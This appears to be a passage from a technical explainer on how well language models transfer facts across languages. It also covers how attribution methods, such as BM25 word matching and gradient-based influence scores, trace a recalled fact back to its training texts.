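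*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure is flawed because it rises as a model becomes more reliable in the source language, even if its other languages don't catch up. If a model answers a hard question correctly 30 percent of the time in every language, its languages are equal, but after a correct answer in German it has only a 30 percent chance of being right in Korean. A model that is always right in both languages scores 100 percent.

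They instead ask each question ten times in every language. If s is the share of correct answers in the source language and t is the average share in the others, they find the slope m that best fits

t = m s

across all the questions. This slope is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, or HAT score. A score of 64 (the slope as a percentage) means that about 64 percent of the success rate in the source language carries over to the others. These are the newest ECLeKTic scores for models of different sizes:

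| Model | Correct in other languages | Original transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 4.6% | 32.1 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.6% | 45.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 15.2% | 56.2 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 19.8% | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 22.6% | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 18.0% | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 25.4% | 61.0 | 82.2 |
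| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8% | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0 | 84.6 |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, correct answers in other languages more than quadrupled, while the HAT score rose by about a third and stopped rising at 12 billion parameters. This rise is uncertain because the smallest model answered so few questions correctly that its true score could be anywhere from 35 to 61. The GPT-OSS score hardly rose with a sixfold increase in size. The differences between families are much larger. GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters scored 16 points higher than Gemma 3 with 27 billion, so training methods seem to matter more than size.

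Part of that difference may come from reasoning before answering, which GPT-OSS does by default. Reasoning raised the HAT score of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 60.4 to 81.7. More than 95 percent of its reasoning was in English, even when the question wasn't. Bajpai and colleagues did not see models translate whole questions into English first, but a model might still recall a fact in English and translate only the answer. English training texts would then influence the Korean answer through the English reasoning, and would not need as direct a connection to the Korean words.

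Transfer on ECLeKTic is weaker between languages with different scripts, where the average HAT score was 61.7, than between languages with the same script, where it was 79.1. On translated maths problems and exam questions, the gap was two points or less, so problems with recalling facts don't simply reflect poor ability in a language.

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints to locate the difficulty more precisely. Without hints, the model was right in both languages 34.5 percent of the time. Telling it to use what it knew in other languages barely helped. Naming the source language raised the figure to 41.4 percent, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4 percent. When the prompt included the relevant passage in the source language, the model was right 94.3 percent of the time. This suggests that the model could easily answer in Korean from a German passage,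 for example, but often couldn't recall the fact without the passage.

Absolute scores depend heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 had transfer scores of 17.2 and 23.5 percent on ECLeKTic. They scored 56.7 and 74.7 percent on *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), another test of factual transfer.

ECLeKTic also assumes that a fact with no Wikipedia article in a language is hard to find elsewhere in that language. This is reasonable on average, but nobody removed texts that state the fact in that language from the models' training data. The articles come from July 2023, and people may since have translated them or written new ones. Several models in the table have training data from 2025 or later, so some of their advantage could come from training on the facts in more languages.

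### Knowing a fact but answering in the wrong language

A failed answer can be as ambiguous as a correct one, because the model may not have the fact available in the second language, or may have it but fail to express it. To distinguish these cases, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) measured how highly OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct answer at each layer, both in English and in the language of the question. Their study, *PolyFact*, covered 58,807 facts in 12 languages.

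For one Spanish question, the model ranked "London" near the top in its later layers but ranked "Londres", the Spanish name, much lower. It had retrieved the fact but failed to translate it into Spanish. This mistake was typical in Russian and in languages that use the Latin alphabet. In languages more distant from English, such as Chinese, the model more often answered in the right language with the wrong fact. The most common failure overall was an incoherent answer, such as a random number.

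If a fact is present in the model but hard to express, training should be able to bring it out without teaching it. Von Rad and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answering correctly in the right language, then tested it on questions without answer options about facts not used in training. Accuracy rose from 24.6 to 33.0 percent in the languages used in training, and from 13.3 to 19.2 percent in ten others. The model must therefore have had some knowledge that it couldn't express before. Most of the improvement came from fewer incoherent answers, though, so the gains don't show how many more facts had transferred from English.

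They also trained the original model further on translated talks, and its free-form accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the languages used in the reinforcement training and by 5.0 points in the others. More bilingual text therefore doesn't reliably make existing knowledge available. But the talks weren't chosen to state the facts in the test, so this result doesn't rule out that a model can learn a fact from a bilingual page that states it.

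In Persian, the model ranked a wrong answer above the right one. SIFT compares only Persian answers with one another, so the model couldn't choose "Princeton" in English letters, and answering in the wrong language can't explain the result.

### Influence without recall

The limited transfer in these studies does not necessarily contradict the 2023 finding by Grosse and colleagues that English texts have more influence on Korean and Turkish answers in larger models. Influence is a change in log-probability, whereas a recall test records only whether the right answer comes first. For example, a model might give a wrong city a probability of 30 percent in Persian and the right one 10 percent. The right city's probability must triple to match the wrong one's, which is a gain of about 1.1 in log-probability. If 60 English texts each add 0.01 to the right city's log-probability, its probability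 rises only to about 18 percent. The model still gives the wrong answer, so a recall test would show no transfer even though every one of those texts had a positive influence.

This could explain why transfer was so rare for subjects with few English mentions. The texts may each have helped a little but been too few to change the answer. A recall test can also make a weak effect look important, because when a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a small influence can change which one it gives.

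The Persian model's size also matters. It had 572 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model in the 2023 study, on which English texts had almost no influence in Korean or Turkish. Based on that study, we would expect limited transfer at this size. The ECLeKTic scores are also compatible with the study's findings, at least up to about 12 billion parameters. Above that size, the scores suggest that any further growth in influence has done little to improve recall, though they compare finished models whose training data was not controlled.

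Training order, as well as size, could have limited transfer. The Persian model learned English first and then Persian, whereas many multilingual models learn their languages together. In the tiny models that Blum and colleagues trained, facts transferred between languages only if the model had developed shared representations early in training. A model that learns Persian late may have less chance to develop them.

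As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the Persian removal experiment with a larger model, or with several sizes of model trained on the same data. The 2023 study included a model with 52 billion parameters but removed no training data, and the Persian study used only one model size. Oji and colleagues also didn't remove the English statements of the facts. They started with an already trained English model, so they inferred its contribution from what was left after removing the Persian sources. Removing the English statements as well would directly measure how much they influence the Persian answers.

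Such an experiment would not need a separate run for every fact, since one altered corpus can leave out all 500, but the compute required still rises steeply with model size. In the study of bilingual documents, each 1.35-billion-parameter model took about 6,144 GPU hours to train on 143 billion tokens. If compute grows in proportion to parameter count, a 52-billion-parameter model would need about 240,000 GPU hours for the same amount of text, and a comparison would need at least two such models.

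## How word-matching search performs as a baseline for fact tracing

The most obvious way to look for the source of a fact is to search the training corpus for the words in the query. This requires very little compute and no access to the model. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the word-matching method BM25 took about five seconds on a CPU to rank 500 documents for 200 queries, while EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods together took nearly three hours on a GPU. On most benchmarks, BM25 is also better than gradient methods at finding texts that state a fact, but those texts often influence the model less than the ones gradient methods pick.

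### How BM25 scores a text

BM25 adds up a score for each query word that a text contains:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × (k₁ + 1) n / (n + k₁ (1 − b + b ℓ))

Here n is the number of times the word w occurs in the text d, and ℓ is the text's length divided by the average length in the corpus. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter, and Yu and colleagues set them to 1.5 and 0.75. With these values, three occurrences of a word in a text of average length count 1.67 times as much as one, and further repetition can't raise this above 2.5 times. In a text twice the average length, a single occurrence counts 0.69 times as much as it would in a text of average length.

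The weight IDF(w), short for inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. If c of the C texts in the corpus contain the word, the weight is

IDF(w) = ln[(C − c + 0.5) / (c + 0.5) + 1]

The 2023 study used a simpler variant that checks only whether a word is present. The fraction is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the sum of the weights of the shared words.

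Suppose a corpus contains one million texts and the query is again "Marie Curie was born in the city of", with the answer "Warsaw". The counts in this table are invented.

| Query word | Texts that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Curie | 10 | 11.5 |
| Warsaw | 100 | 9.2 |
| Marie | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| born | 10,000 | 4.6 |
| city | 50,000 | 3.0 |
| was, in, the, of | 500,000 each | 0.69 each |

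With these weights, the simpler variant gives the following scores:

| Text | States the fact? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." | Yes | 33.6 |
| "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie." | Yes | 29.7 |
| "Madame Curie was a native of Warsaw." | Yes | 22.1 |
| "Marie Curie was awarded two Nobel Prizes." | No | 19.1 |
| "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize was a native of Warsaw." | Yes, without her name | 11.3 |
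| "Warsaw expects rain on Thursday." | No | 9.2 |
| "마리 퀴리는 바르샤바에서 태어났다." | Yes, in Korean | 0 |

Rewording a text lowers its score only a little if the names stay, because "Curie" and "Warsaw" account for most of the score. A sentence that states the fact without naming Curie ranks below one about her prizes. If the first sentence also replaced "Warsaw" with "the Polish capital", its score would drop to 2.1.

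The Korean sentence scores zero because it contains none of the query words. A translation can still score if it shares words with the query. The French sentence "Marie Curie est née à Varsovie" would score 18.4 for her name alone.

The ranking also ignores word order, so it puts the sentence about her birthplace above "Madame Curie was a native of Warsaw", even though the second sentence should help the model more.

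### Word matching as a first filter

Influence scores take a lot of computation, so the 2023 study computed them only for the 10,000 texts that best matched a query in a word search. In the example corpus, 50,000 texts contain the word "city" and so score at least 3.0 in the word search. A shortlist of 10,000 would leave out both the Korean translation and the sentence about the Polish capital. The influence function would never score either of them, even if they were the main reason for the model's answer.

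The researchers warned of this bias, which also makes comparisons hard to interpret. If two queries have different influential texts, the cause may be the model or the shortlist. Comparisons between model sizes have the same problem, because a shortlist without translations would hide whether a larger model drew more on them.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested how well one attribution method can substitute for another. They compared 12 methods on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five datasets. For random pairs of training documents, they used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same kind, such as two gradient methods. Between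 different kinds, only word matching and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy.

Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise using a filter of the same kind as the final method. But their test doesn't measure how many of the most influential texts a BM25 shortlist would lose. They drew 1,000 random documents for each comparison, so most of the documents probably had little to do with the query, whereas a filter only has to keep the few most influential ones.

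### Searching for exact strings

Some tools search for exact strings instead of separate words. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, so that people can count how often a string appears or retrieve the documents that contain it. The index is less than half the size of the text, and counting a short string takes under half a second.

An infini-gram model uses such counts to predict the next word. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and divides two counts:

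P(next word) = count(ending + next word) / count(ending)

If no text contains "Curie was born in the city of" but some contain "was born in the city of", exact matching drops Curie's name, and the model's prediction depends entirely on where other people were born.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches the OLMo models' full training data, trillions of tokens, for strings that appear in a chatbot's reply. It takes about 4.5 seconds per reply. If the reply is "Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw", the near-verbatim training sentence shares the string "Marie Curie was born in", while "Madame Curie was a native of Warsaw" shares nothing longer than "Curie was", and the Korean sentence shares nothing. This search is therefore more sensitive to rewording than BM25, which gives full credit for the names wherever they occur.

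Renaming variables in computer code causes the same problem. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), each new name breaks up a matching string, and the remaining fragments occur in many other programs. OLMoTrace outperformed a method that compares sets of short fingerprints on passages of 7 tokens, but scored about 30 to 45 points lower than that method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

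Developers also use exact string matching to check whether a corpus contains benchmark questions. Xu and colleagues split each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and call the question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its strings occur in the corpus. They find contamination of up to 40 percent in SQuAD, a reading test. This method would count a translated copy of a question as clean, so its figures can miss semantic duplicates.

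### Finding texts that state the fact

Benchmarks for fact tracing usually have an answer key that lists the training texts stating each fact. A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct text. For example, a query scores 1/4 if its first correct text is ranked fourth.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced the first such benchmark, FTRACE, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and tested facts that it got right only after this training. BM25 scored 0.776 and the best attribution method scored 0.677, even though the attribution methods had the easier task of ranking a shortlist that included every correct sentence.

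On a second set of facts, about invented entities, the order was reversed, with the gradient method TracIn scoring a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scoring 0.877. Each entity had several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", which left BM25 fewer words to match. Wording alone can't explain the reversal, though, because the model also could not have known these facts beforehand, which makes it easier for a gradient method to detect where it learned them.

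Shortlists can make attribution methods look much better than they are. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, another gradient method, on shortlists with about 300 wrong sentences per query, it scored 0.401. When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in their Wikipedia set, it scored 0.001.

Their own method, TrackStar, can search a whole pretraining corpus. It compresses each text's gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature, and rescales the result to a standard length. It also gives less weight to features that the test queries have in common, such as their sentence template. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of C4, an English web corpus:

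| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a fact-stating text in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a search by text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without curvature correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| The same without rescaling | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding a statement of the fact, but a training step on the examples TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's. A search method that found more statements of the fact probably still wouldn't match TrackStar's effect on the probability, since in the Wikipedia test described earlier, even sentences already known to state the fact raised it less than TrackStar's examples did.

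The answer key for C4 came from a language model that judged whether each passage supported the fact. A manual check found that the model was wrong about 13 percent of the passages it accepted and 11 percent of those it rejected. Some of these errors may favour BM25, since the model could easily accept a passage that contains both names without stating the fact. However, the errors are unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

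#### A conflicting result on a small model

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found that texts retrieved by BM25 had far more effect than TrackStar's on a small model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia. A training step on BM25's top ten texts changed the likelihood of a sentence by 57 percent on average, compared with 8.9 percent for TrackStar's texts and 8.8 percent for random ones.

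Their test differs from the one on C4 in ways that favour BM25. The queries were whole sentences that the model had written, so a text with the same phrases could have a strong effect. The measure counted both rises and falls in likelihood. They also left out the part of TrackStar that gives less weight to features the queries share. Since TrackStar did no better than chance here, the result is probably better evidence of its failure in this setting than of how BM25 compares with a gradient method that works.

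### Removing the shared phrasing

Rewording a query doesn't necessarily make it hard for BM25, as Yu and colleagues show with CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents.

In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns the same value. The documents included tutorials, cheat sheets and test files, none of which contained the phrase "the output of". A query read "The output of f7(67) is", and no document had used the number 67. Another task taught rules for sorting objects. For example, the documents might explain that a suitcase goes to one queue if it has a red strap and to another if it doesn't, and the query might ask about a valise with a new combination of properties.

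The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, up to 50. They also made a harder version of the function task by adding a distractor for every document. Each distractor repeated the query's phrasing and the correct value but named a different function. Recall was the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranked in its top N.

| Task | BM25 | EK-FAC, standard | EK-FAC, modified | Plain gradients, standard | Plain gradients, modified |
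|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Sorting rules | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

BM25 did so well because the rare words stayed the same when the phrasing changed. A function's name occurs only in the documents about that function, much as "Curie" occurs in only ten texts of the example corpus. In the sorting task, the query shares words like "torn" and "strap" with the right documents, even though "valise" is new. To fairly test influence without shared words, researchers would have to change the names as well as the sentences.

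#### Why gradient methods missed the documents

The model must have learned the facts from the documents, so low recall here is a failure of the gradient methods. Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to two common choices in how researchers calculate the scores.

The first is the loss. Training normally uses the negative log-probability of each token. Suppose that we replace this with the negative log-odds, −ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model gives to the token. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size:

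∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_odds

With the usual loss, a token that the model predicts with 99 percent probability has one-fiftieth of the weight it would have at 50 percent. After fine-tuning, the model assigns nearly full probability to the tokens that state the fact, so they have almost no effect on the document's score. The log-odds loss doesn't reduce the weight of tokens that the model predicts with high probability.

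The second choice is to average over the whole document. Only a few of its roughly 240 tokens may be relevant to the fact, and the rest add noise. The modified scores therefore average only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, recall for plain gradients rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with this change alone, to 0.35 with the log-odds loss alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

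Some of BM25's lead on older benchmarks may therefore come from poorly calculated gradient scores rather than a real difference between stating a fact and influencing an answer. It is hard to tell how much, because the CATT models saw each document between 4 and 200 times, which made them unusually certain of its tokens, whereas the C4 models went through their corpus only twice. TrackStar's recall with distractors was also still only 0.13 after both changes.

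### Removing the texts and retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds loss on FTRACE by removing texts and retraining. They chose 50 facts that a fine-tuned 300-million-parameter mT5 model had learned. According to the annotations, 11,522 training examples stated one of these facts. They removed either these examples or the same number of each method's top-ranked examples, then fine-tuned the model again. Without any removal, the model got about 86 percent of the facts right.

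| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| BM25's picks | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| TRAK's picks, standard | 13% | 8 points | 4.2 points |
| TRAK's picks, log-odds | 24% | 40 points | 11.7 points |
| EK-FAC's picks, standard | 17% | 30 points | 10.9 points |
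| EK-FAC's picks, log-odds | 27% | 44 points | 15.3 points |

BM25 found most of the annotated examples, while EK-FAC found only about a quarter. But removing the examples BM25 picked did much less damage than removing those EK-FAC picked. This supports the tail-patch results with a measure that doesn't depend on gradients.

Removing the examples that EK-FAC picked with the log-odds loss also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by 15 points, which suggests that some of these examples taught the model what kind of answer to give rather than the particular facts. Subtracting this wider effect leaves a drop of about 29 points for EK-FAC and 13 for BM25, which is a smaller gap than before but still a large one.

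The model kept most of the facts after losing every annotated example. One reason could be that mT5 had already seen all of Wikipedia in pretraining, and the experiment removed a fact's sources only from the fine-tuning data. mT5 couldn't answer these questions before fine-tuning, but it may have needed only a little more training to do so, which related texts could have supplied.

### A benchmark where BM25 falls behind

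Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that earlier fact-tracing tests favour methods that detect shared words. They added a version in which paraphrasing reduces the overlap between the facts and the training texts. Yu and colleagues cite this benchmark as one where BM25 trails gradient methods, unlike in FTRACE and the TrackStar study.

Wording is a plausible explanation, but the benchmarks also differ in their training texts and in how they construct queries. CATT changed the phrasing too, and BM25 still scored nearly perfectly. The outcome probably depends on whether a paraphrase keeps the rare names. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on all of their tasks, which also include choosing training data and filtering out toxic text.

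### The argument that scale will defeat word matching

If larger models draw more on rewordings and translations, one might expect BM25 to become a worse baseline as models grow. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Larger models draw more on texts that share a query's content but few of its words.
2. BM25 can't find such texts.
3. Benchmarks for fact tracing reward methods for finding the texts that a model draws on.
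4. Therefore, BM25's scores on these benchmarks will fall as models grow.

The first premise has some support, but the evidence is weakest for simple facts. In the 2023 comparison of models of different sizes, the top-ranked texts for queries about simple facts often stated the fact, even for the smallest model.

The second premise is true of the Korean sentence, though a search using multilingual embeddings might still find that sentence. The premise is false for most rewordings that keep the names, because a text usually has to name a person to say where she was born. BM25 can therefore find many paraphrases that look quite different from the query.

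The argument fails at its third premise. Mean reciprocal rank and recall measure how well a method finds the texts in an answer key, and the key depends on what the texts state, not on what influenced the model. BM25 doesn't use the model either, so on the same queries and corpus its score of 0.687 would be identical for a model with 154 million parameters and one with 8 billion. The score could change only if researchers chose different queries for each model, as they would on FTRACE, which tests the facts a particular model has learned.

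In tests by Chang and colleagues, TrackStar's score rose with model size and training. Gradient methods such as TrackStar might therefore overtake BM25 one day, although at 8 billion parameters TrackStar's score was still only half of BM25's.

This trend doesn't show that larger models rely less on shared words. An English sentence that states a fact normally contains both names in that fact, while many of the other texts TrackStar retrieves contain only one or neither. If influential texts state the fact more often in larger models, they may well share more of the query's rare words. The trend may also arise because TrackStar works better on larger models.

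An answer key can also leave out foreign-language sources. FTRACE relies on annotations that locate a fact's subject and object in Wikipedia sentences, and C4 is an English corpus. Suppose four English texts and six Korean ones state where Curie was born, and BM25 finds all the English texts but none of the Korean ones. Its recall is 100 percent if the key lists only the English texts, and 40 percent if the key lists all ten. The first figure doesn't reflect BM25's failure to find the Korean texts, but neither figure depends on the size of the language model.

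BM25's score can still depend on the model if we measure how much of the influence on an answer comes from the texts it finds. Suppose the Korean texts supply 10 percent of the total influence in a small model and 40 percent in a large one. The most that BM25 could account for would then fall from 90 to 60 percent, even though it returned the same texts. This would require a corpus with many such sources and a real shift towards them in larger models.

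None of the experiments with BM25 directly tests the effect of model scale. Its tail-patch score on C4 comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, CATT uses one with 4 billion, and the FTRACE retraining uses one with 300 million. A useful comparison would need models of several sizes and shares of influence instead of raw values.

The closest evidence on model size comes from Schoenegger and Roth, whose study included four sizes of Qwen3. If larger models relied less on shared words, agreement between BM25 and gradient methods should fall as models grow. In the study, the choice of model made little difference to how well methods agreed. But BM25 and gradient methods agreed so little to begin with that a decline would be hard to see. Also, most of the training data was for following instructions or solving problems, not recalling facts.

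## Finding the source of a fact stated only in another language or wording

BM25 gives a Persian sentence a score of zero on an English query, even if the sentence states the fact plainly. Finding such a sentence takes a longer search, and each step can miss it. The searcher also has to decide what counts as a "source", because people use the word in different senses.

### Three meanings of "source"

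The source of a recalled fact can be:

- a statement, meaning a training text that states or implies the fact
- a necessary text, without which the model would not recall the fact
- the original, which people or machines translated or rewrote to produce other versions.

A reader who doubts an answer needs a statement to check it against. A developer who wants the model to stop giving that answer needs to find the texts necessary for it, and an author who wants credit will point to the original. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attribution criteria into similarity to existing content, causal influence on the model, and whether developers used the data at all. Causal influence corresponds to necessary texts and similarity very roughly to statements, but none of these criteria identifies an original.

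The meanings come apart in hard cases:

| Case | Statements | Necessary texts | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Persian texts state the fact, and someone asks in English | The Persian texts | Some or all of the Persian texts, unless the model guessed | The first Persian version, or a foreign text that it translates |
| English and Persian texts both state the fact | All of them | Perhaps neither language on its own | Whichever version came first |
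| Every training copy is a machine translation | All the accurate translations | Some or all of the translations | The page that the machine translated, which may not be in the corpus |

A single text is rarely necessary for an answer, since most influences are too small to decide it. Usually the best we can find is a group of texts that is necessary, and there may be several such groups. If three Persian pages state where Marie Curie was born and the model needs any two of them to answer correctly, removing any pair will make it fail, so all three pairs are equally good candidates for the source.

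When both languages state the fact, the result depends on what else is in the corpus. In this invented example, a developer trains four models:

| Statements kept in the corpus | Log-probability of "Warsaw" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| Persian only | −3.0 | 5% |
| English only | −1.0 | 37% |
| Both | −0.9 | 41% |

Removing the Persian texts from the full corpus lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, but adding them to a corpus with no English statements raises it by 3.0. One way to divide the credit is to average the two figures for each language, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives 1.55 to the Persian texts and 3.55 to the English ones, which add up to the total rise of 5.1. This requires four training runs instead of two, and the number doubles with each additional language.

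### When the training copies are translations

Machine translation now produces training text on the scale of whole web corpora. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) used open translation models to translate about 155 million English web documents into 36 other languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. Some languages have two or three versions from different translation systems, so one English page can have as many as 57 translations in the collection.

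Developers have a reason to use such data. In tests on five languages, models trained on the translations needed about 72 percent fewer tokens to match the final score of models trained on ordinary web text in those languages. But the English originals had passed a strict quality filter, so the advantage may come from better pages rather than translation.

If a developer trains a model on the translations and leaves out the English, the corpus may contain dozens of statements of a fact from an English page but not the original. The original then has no influence in the sense used here, because it is not in the corpus to be removed. But the translations would not exist without it, so its author may have a good claim to credit that influence scores will not reflect.

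The influence is also split among the translations. If each of 57 translations had an influence of 0.01, none would stand out in a ranking. Together they would contribute 0.57 if their effects added up, enough to multiply the answer's probability by about 1.8. Idahl and colleagues make these scores possible to sum because each row of the collection keeps the identifier of the web page it came from. The original can then be found by looking up the identifier, if the developer has kept it.

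The identifier leads only to the page that the machine translated, which may itself be a copy or a translation. Idahl and colleagues mention another collection, FineTranslations, which contains English translations of text from more than 500 languages. A statement first written in Persian could therefore enter a training corpus only in English. Someone might easily find it with a word search and wrongly conclude that the fact came from an English page.

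Translation can also introduce a new claim. The smaller models behind MultiSynt/MT translate one sentence at a time, so they can mistranslate a pronoun whose meaning depends on the previous sentence. If a translation then attributes a birthplace to the wrong person, the English page is still its source but doesn't state the "fact" that the language model learned from the translation.

### Searching for a Persian statement

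Suppose Marie Curie's birthplace appears only in the Persian pages of a model's training corpus, but the model still answers "Warsaw" when asked in English. Someone looking for the source of that answer doesn't know which language to search, or whether the model just guessed a Polish city.

#### Names and translated queries

The search can begin with a list of the entities' names in other languages and scripts. Wikidata, a public database of facts, helps because it links each entity's names in all languages to one identifier. In Persian, Marie Curie is "ماری کوری" and Warsaw is "ورشو". The list also needs variant spellings. For example, people type the last letter of "ماری" with either a Persian or an Arabic character, and an exact search for one will miss the other.

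Such variants are common in real text. *MargEmbed-Akan* (Annan, Aziz and Moore, 2026) studied questions in Twi, a Ghanaian language with two letters that standard keyboards lack. In a test set of 486 questions by native speakers, 181 used look-alike characters such as a Greek epsilon.

Making the list takes little work, and for Wikipedia much of that work is already done. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, linked 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. An audit found that about 92 percent of the links were correct. But the procedure missed an estimated 24 percent of the evidence it should have found, and 36 percent in the languages with the fewest resources. In a sample of 300 missed facts, the most common cause was paraphrase, at 45 percent, and another 18 percent lacked a link to the entity. FactNet also looks for a fact only on the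 page about its subject, so it would miss Curie's birth if the Persian edition mentioned it only on the page about Warsaw.

The next step is to translate the query and run a word search on the Persian texts. Translating one sentence costs almost nothing, even into dozens of languages, and this can work better than more elaborate methods. Annan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which searching with an untranslated Twi question put the right English passage in the top ten only 21.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.0 percent after machine translation and 66.7 percent after human translation. Machine translation errors therefore lowered the success rate by nearly nine points.

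A translated query, like any word search, still misses rewordings that leave out the names. Translating the corpus into English instead would miss them too, and would take much more compute. MultiSynt/MT used about 3.1 million GPU-hours to produce 2.2 trillion tokens with its larger translation models. At that average rate, translating a Persian corpus of 60 billion tokens would take roughly 85,000 GPU-hours, though small translation models would need far fewer.

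#### Dense retrieval across languages

Dense retrieval does not require the query and the source to share words. An embedding model turns the query and each text into a vector, and the search returns the texts whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. A multilingual model should place a sentence close to its translation.

Many of these models favour texts in the language of the query. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the relevant passage existed in 14 languages, but 10 of the top 14 results for an English query were irrelevant English passages. On a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, one widely used model, multilingual-e5-large, found 30.2 percent of the relevant texts in its top 20 results, but only 9.5 percent of those in languages other than English. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports that the multilingual-e5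 family's bias towards the query's language is almost as strong as BM25's. XLM-R retrieves texts in languages with distinct scripts, such as Chinese and Russian, too rarely.

Jang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how far each language lies from English in the vector space. For N pairs of an English text and its Persian translation, they average the difference between the two vectors:

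V = (1/N) Σᵢ (z_Persian,i − z_English,i)

They then replace the vector z of every Persian text in the index with z − αV, where α is between 0 and 1. This raised the average ranking score of multilingual-e5-large from 0.633 to 0.737, but raised BGE-M3's only from 0.715 to 0.717. A simpler remedy is to search each language separately, so that Persian texts are ranked only against one another. Both remedies require correct language labels, and a Persian passage inside an English page would probably be mislabeled.

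The best test of how much harder retrieval becomes across languages comes from fact-checking. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. In one track, systems searched only claims in the same language as the post. In the other, they searched about 272,000 claims in 11 languages. A system succeeded on a post if its top ten results included at least one matching claim.

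One entry came from Rastogi (2025), in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, who combined several small embedding models, using English translations for the cross-language track. These were the success rates:

| System | Same-language track | Cross-language track |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Rastogi | 0.923 | 0.798 |
| Multilingual E5-Large, without further training | 0.859 | 0.637 |
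| BM25 on English translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| GTR-T5-Large, an English embedding model, on translations | 0.730 | 0.705 |

The gap doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the tracks also differ in their posts and in the number of claims to search. For example, the same-language track had only 583 Thai claims. Some correct answers may also have counted as failures, since the answer key lacks many links between languages.

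However, the second track is easier than its name suggests, because about 36 percent of its pairs are in a single language. If the best system did as well on those pairs as in the first track, its success rate on the rest would be about 0.80, compared with 0.859 for the whole track. Another 44 percent of the pairs match Hindi posts with English claims, so the results are only weak evidence of how well systems find Persian texts with an English query.

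BM25 lost 21 points between the tracks even though all the texts were in English translation, while GTR-T5-Large lost less than three. Perhaps translations from two different languages use different words for the same thing, which hurts word search more than embedding search. But Rastogi found that embedding search sometimes ranked the wrong claims high because they named the same people or places as the post. In a search for Curie's birthplace, pages about her prizes could rank high for the same reason.

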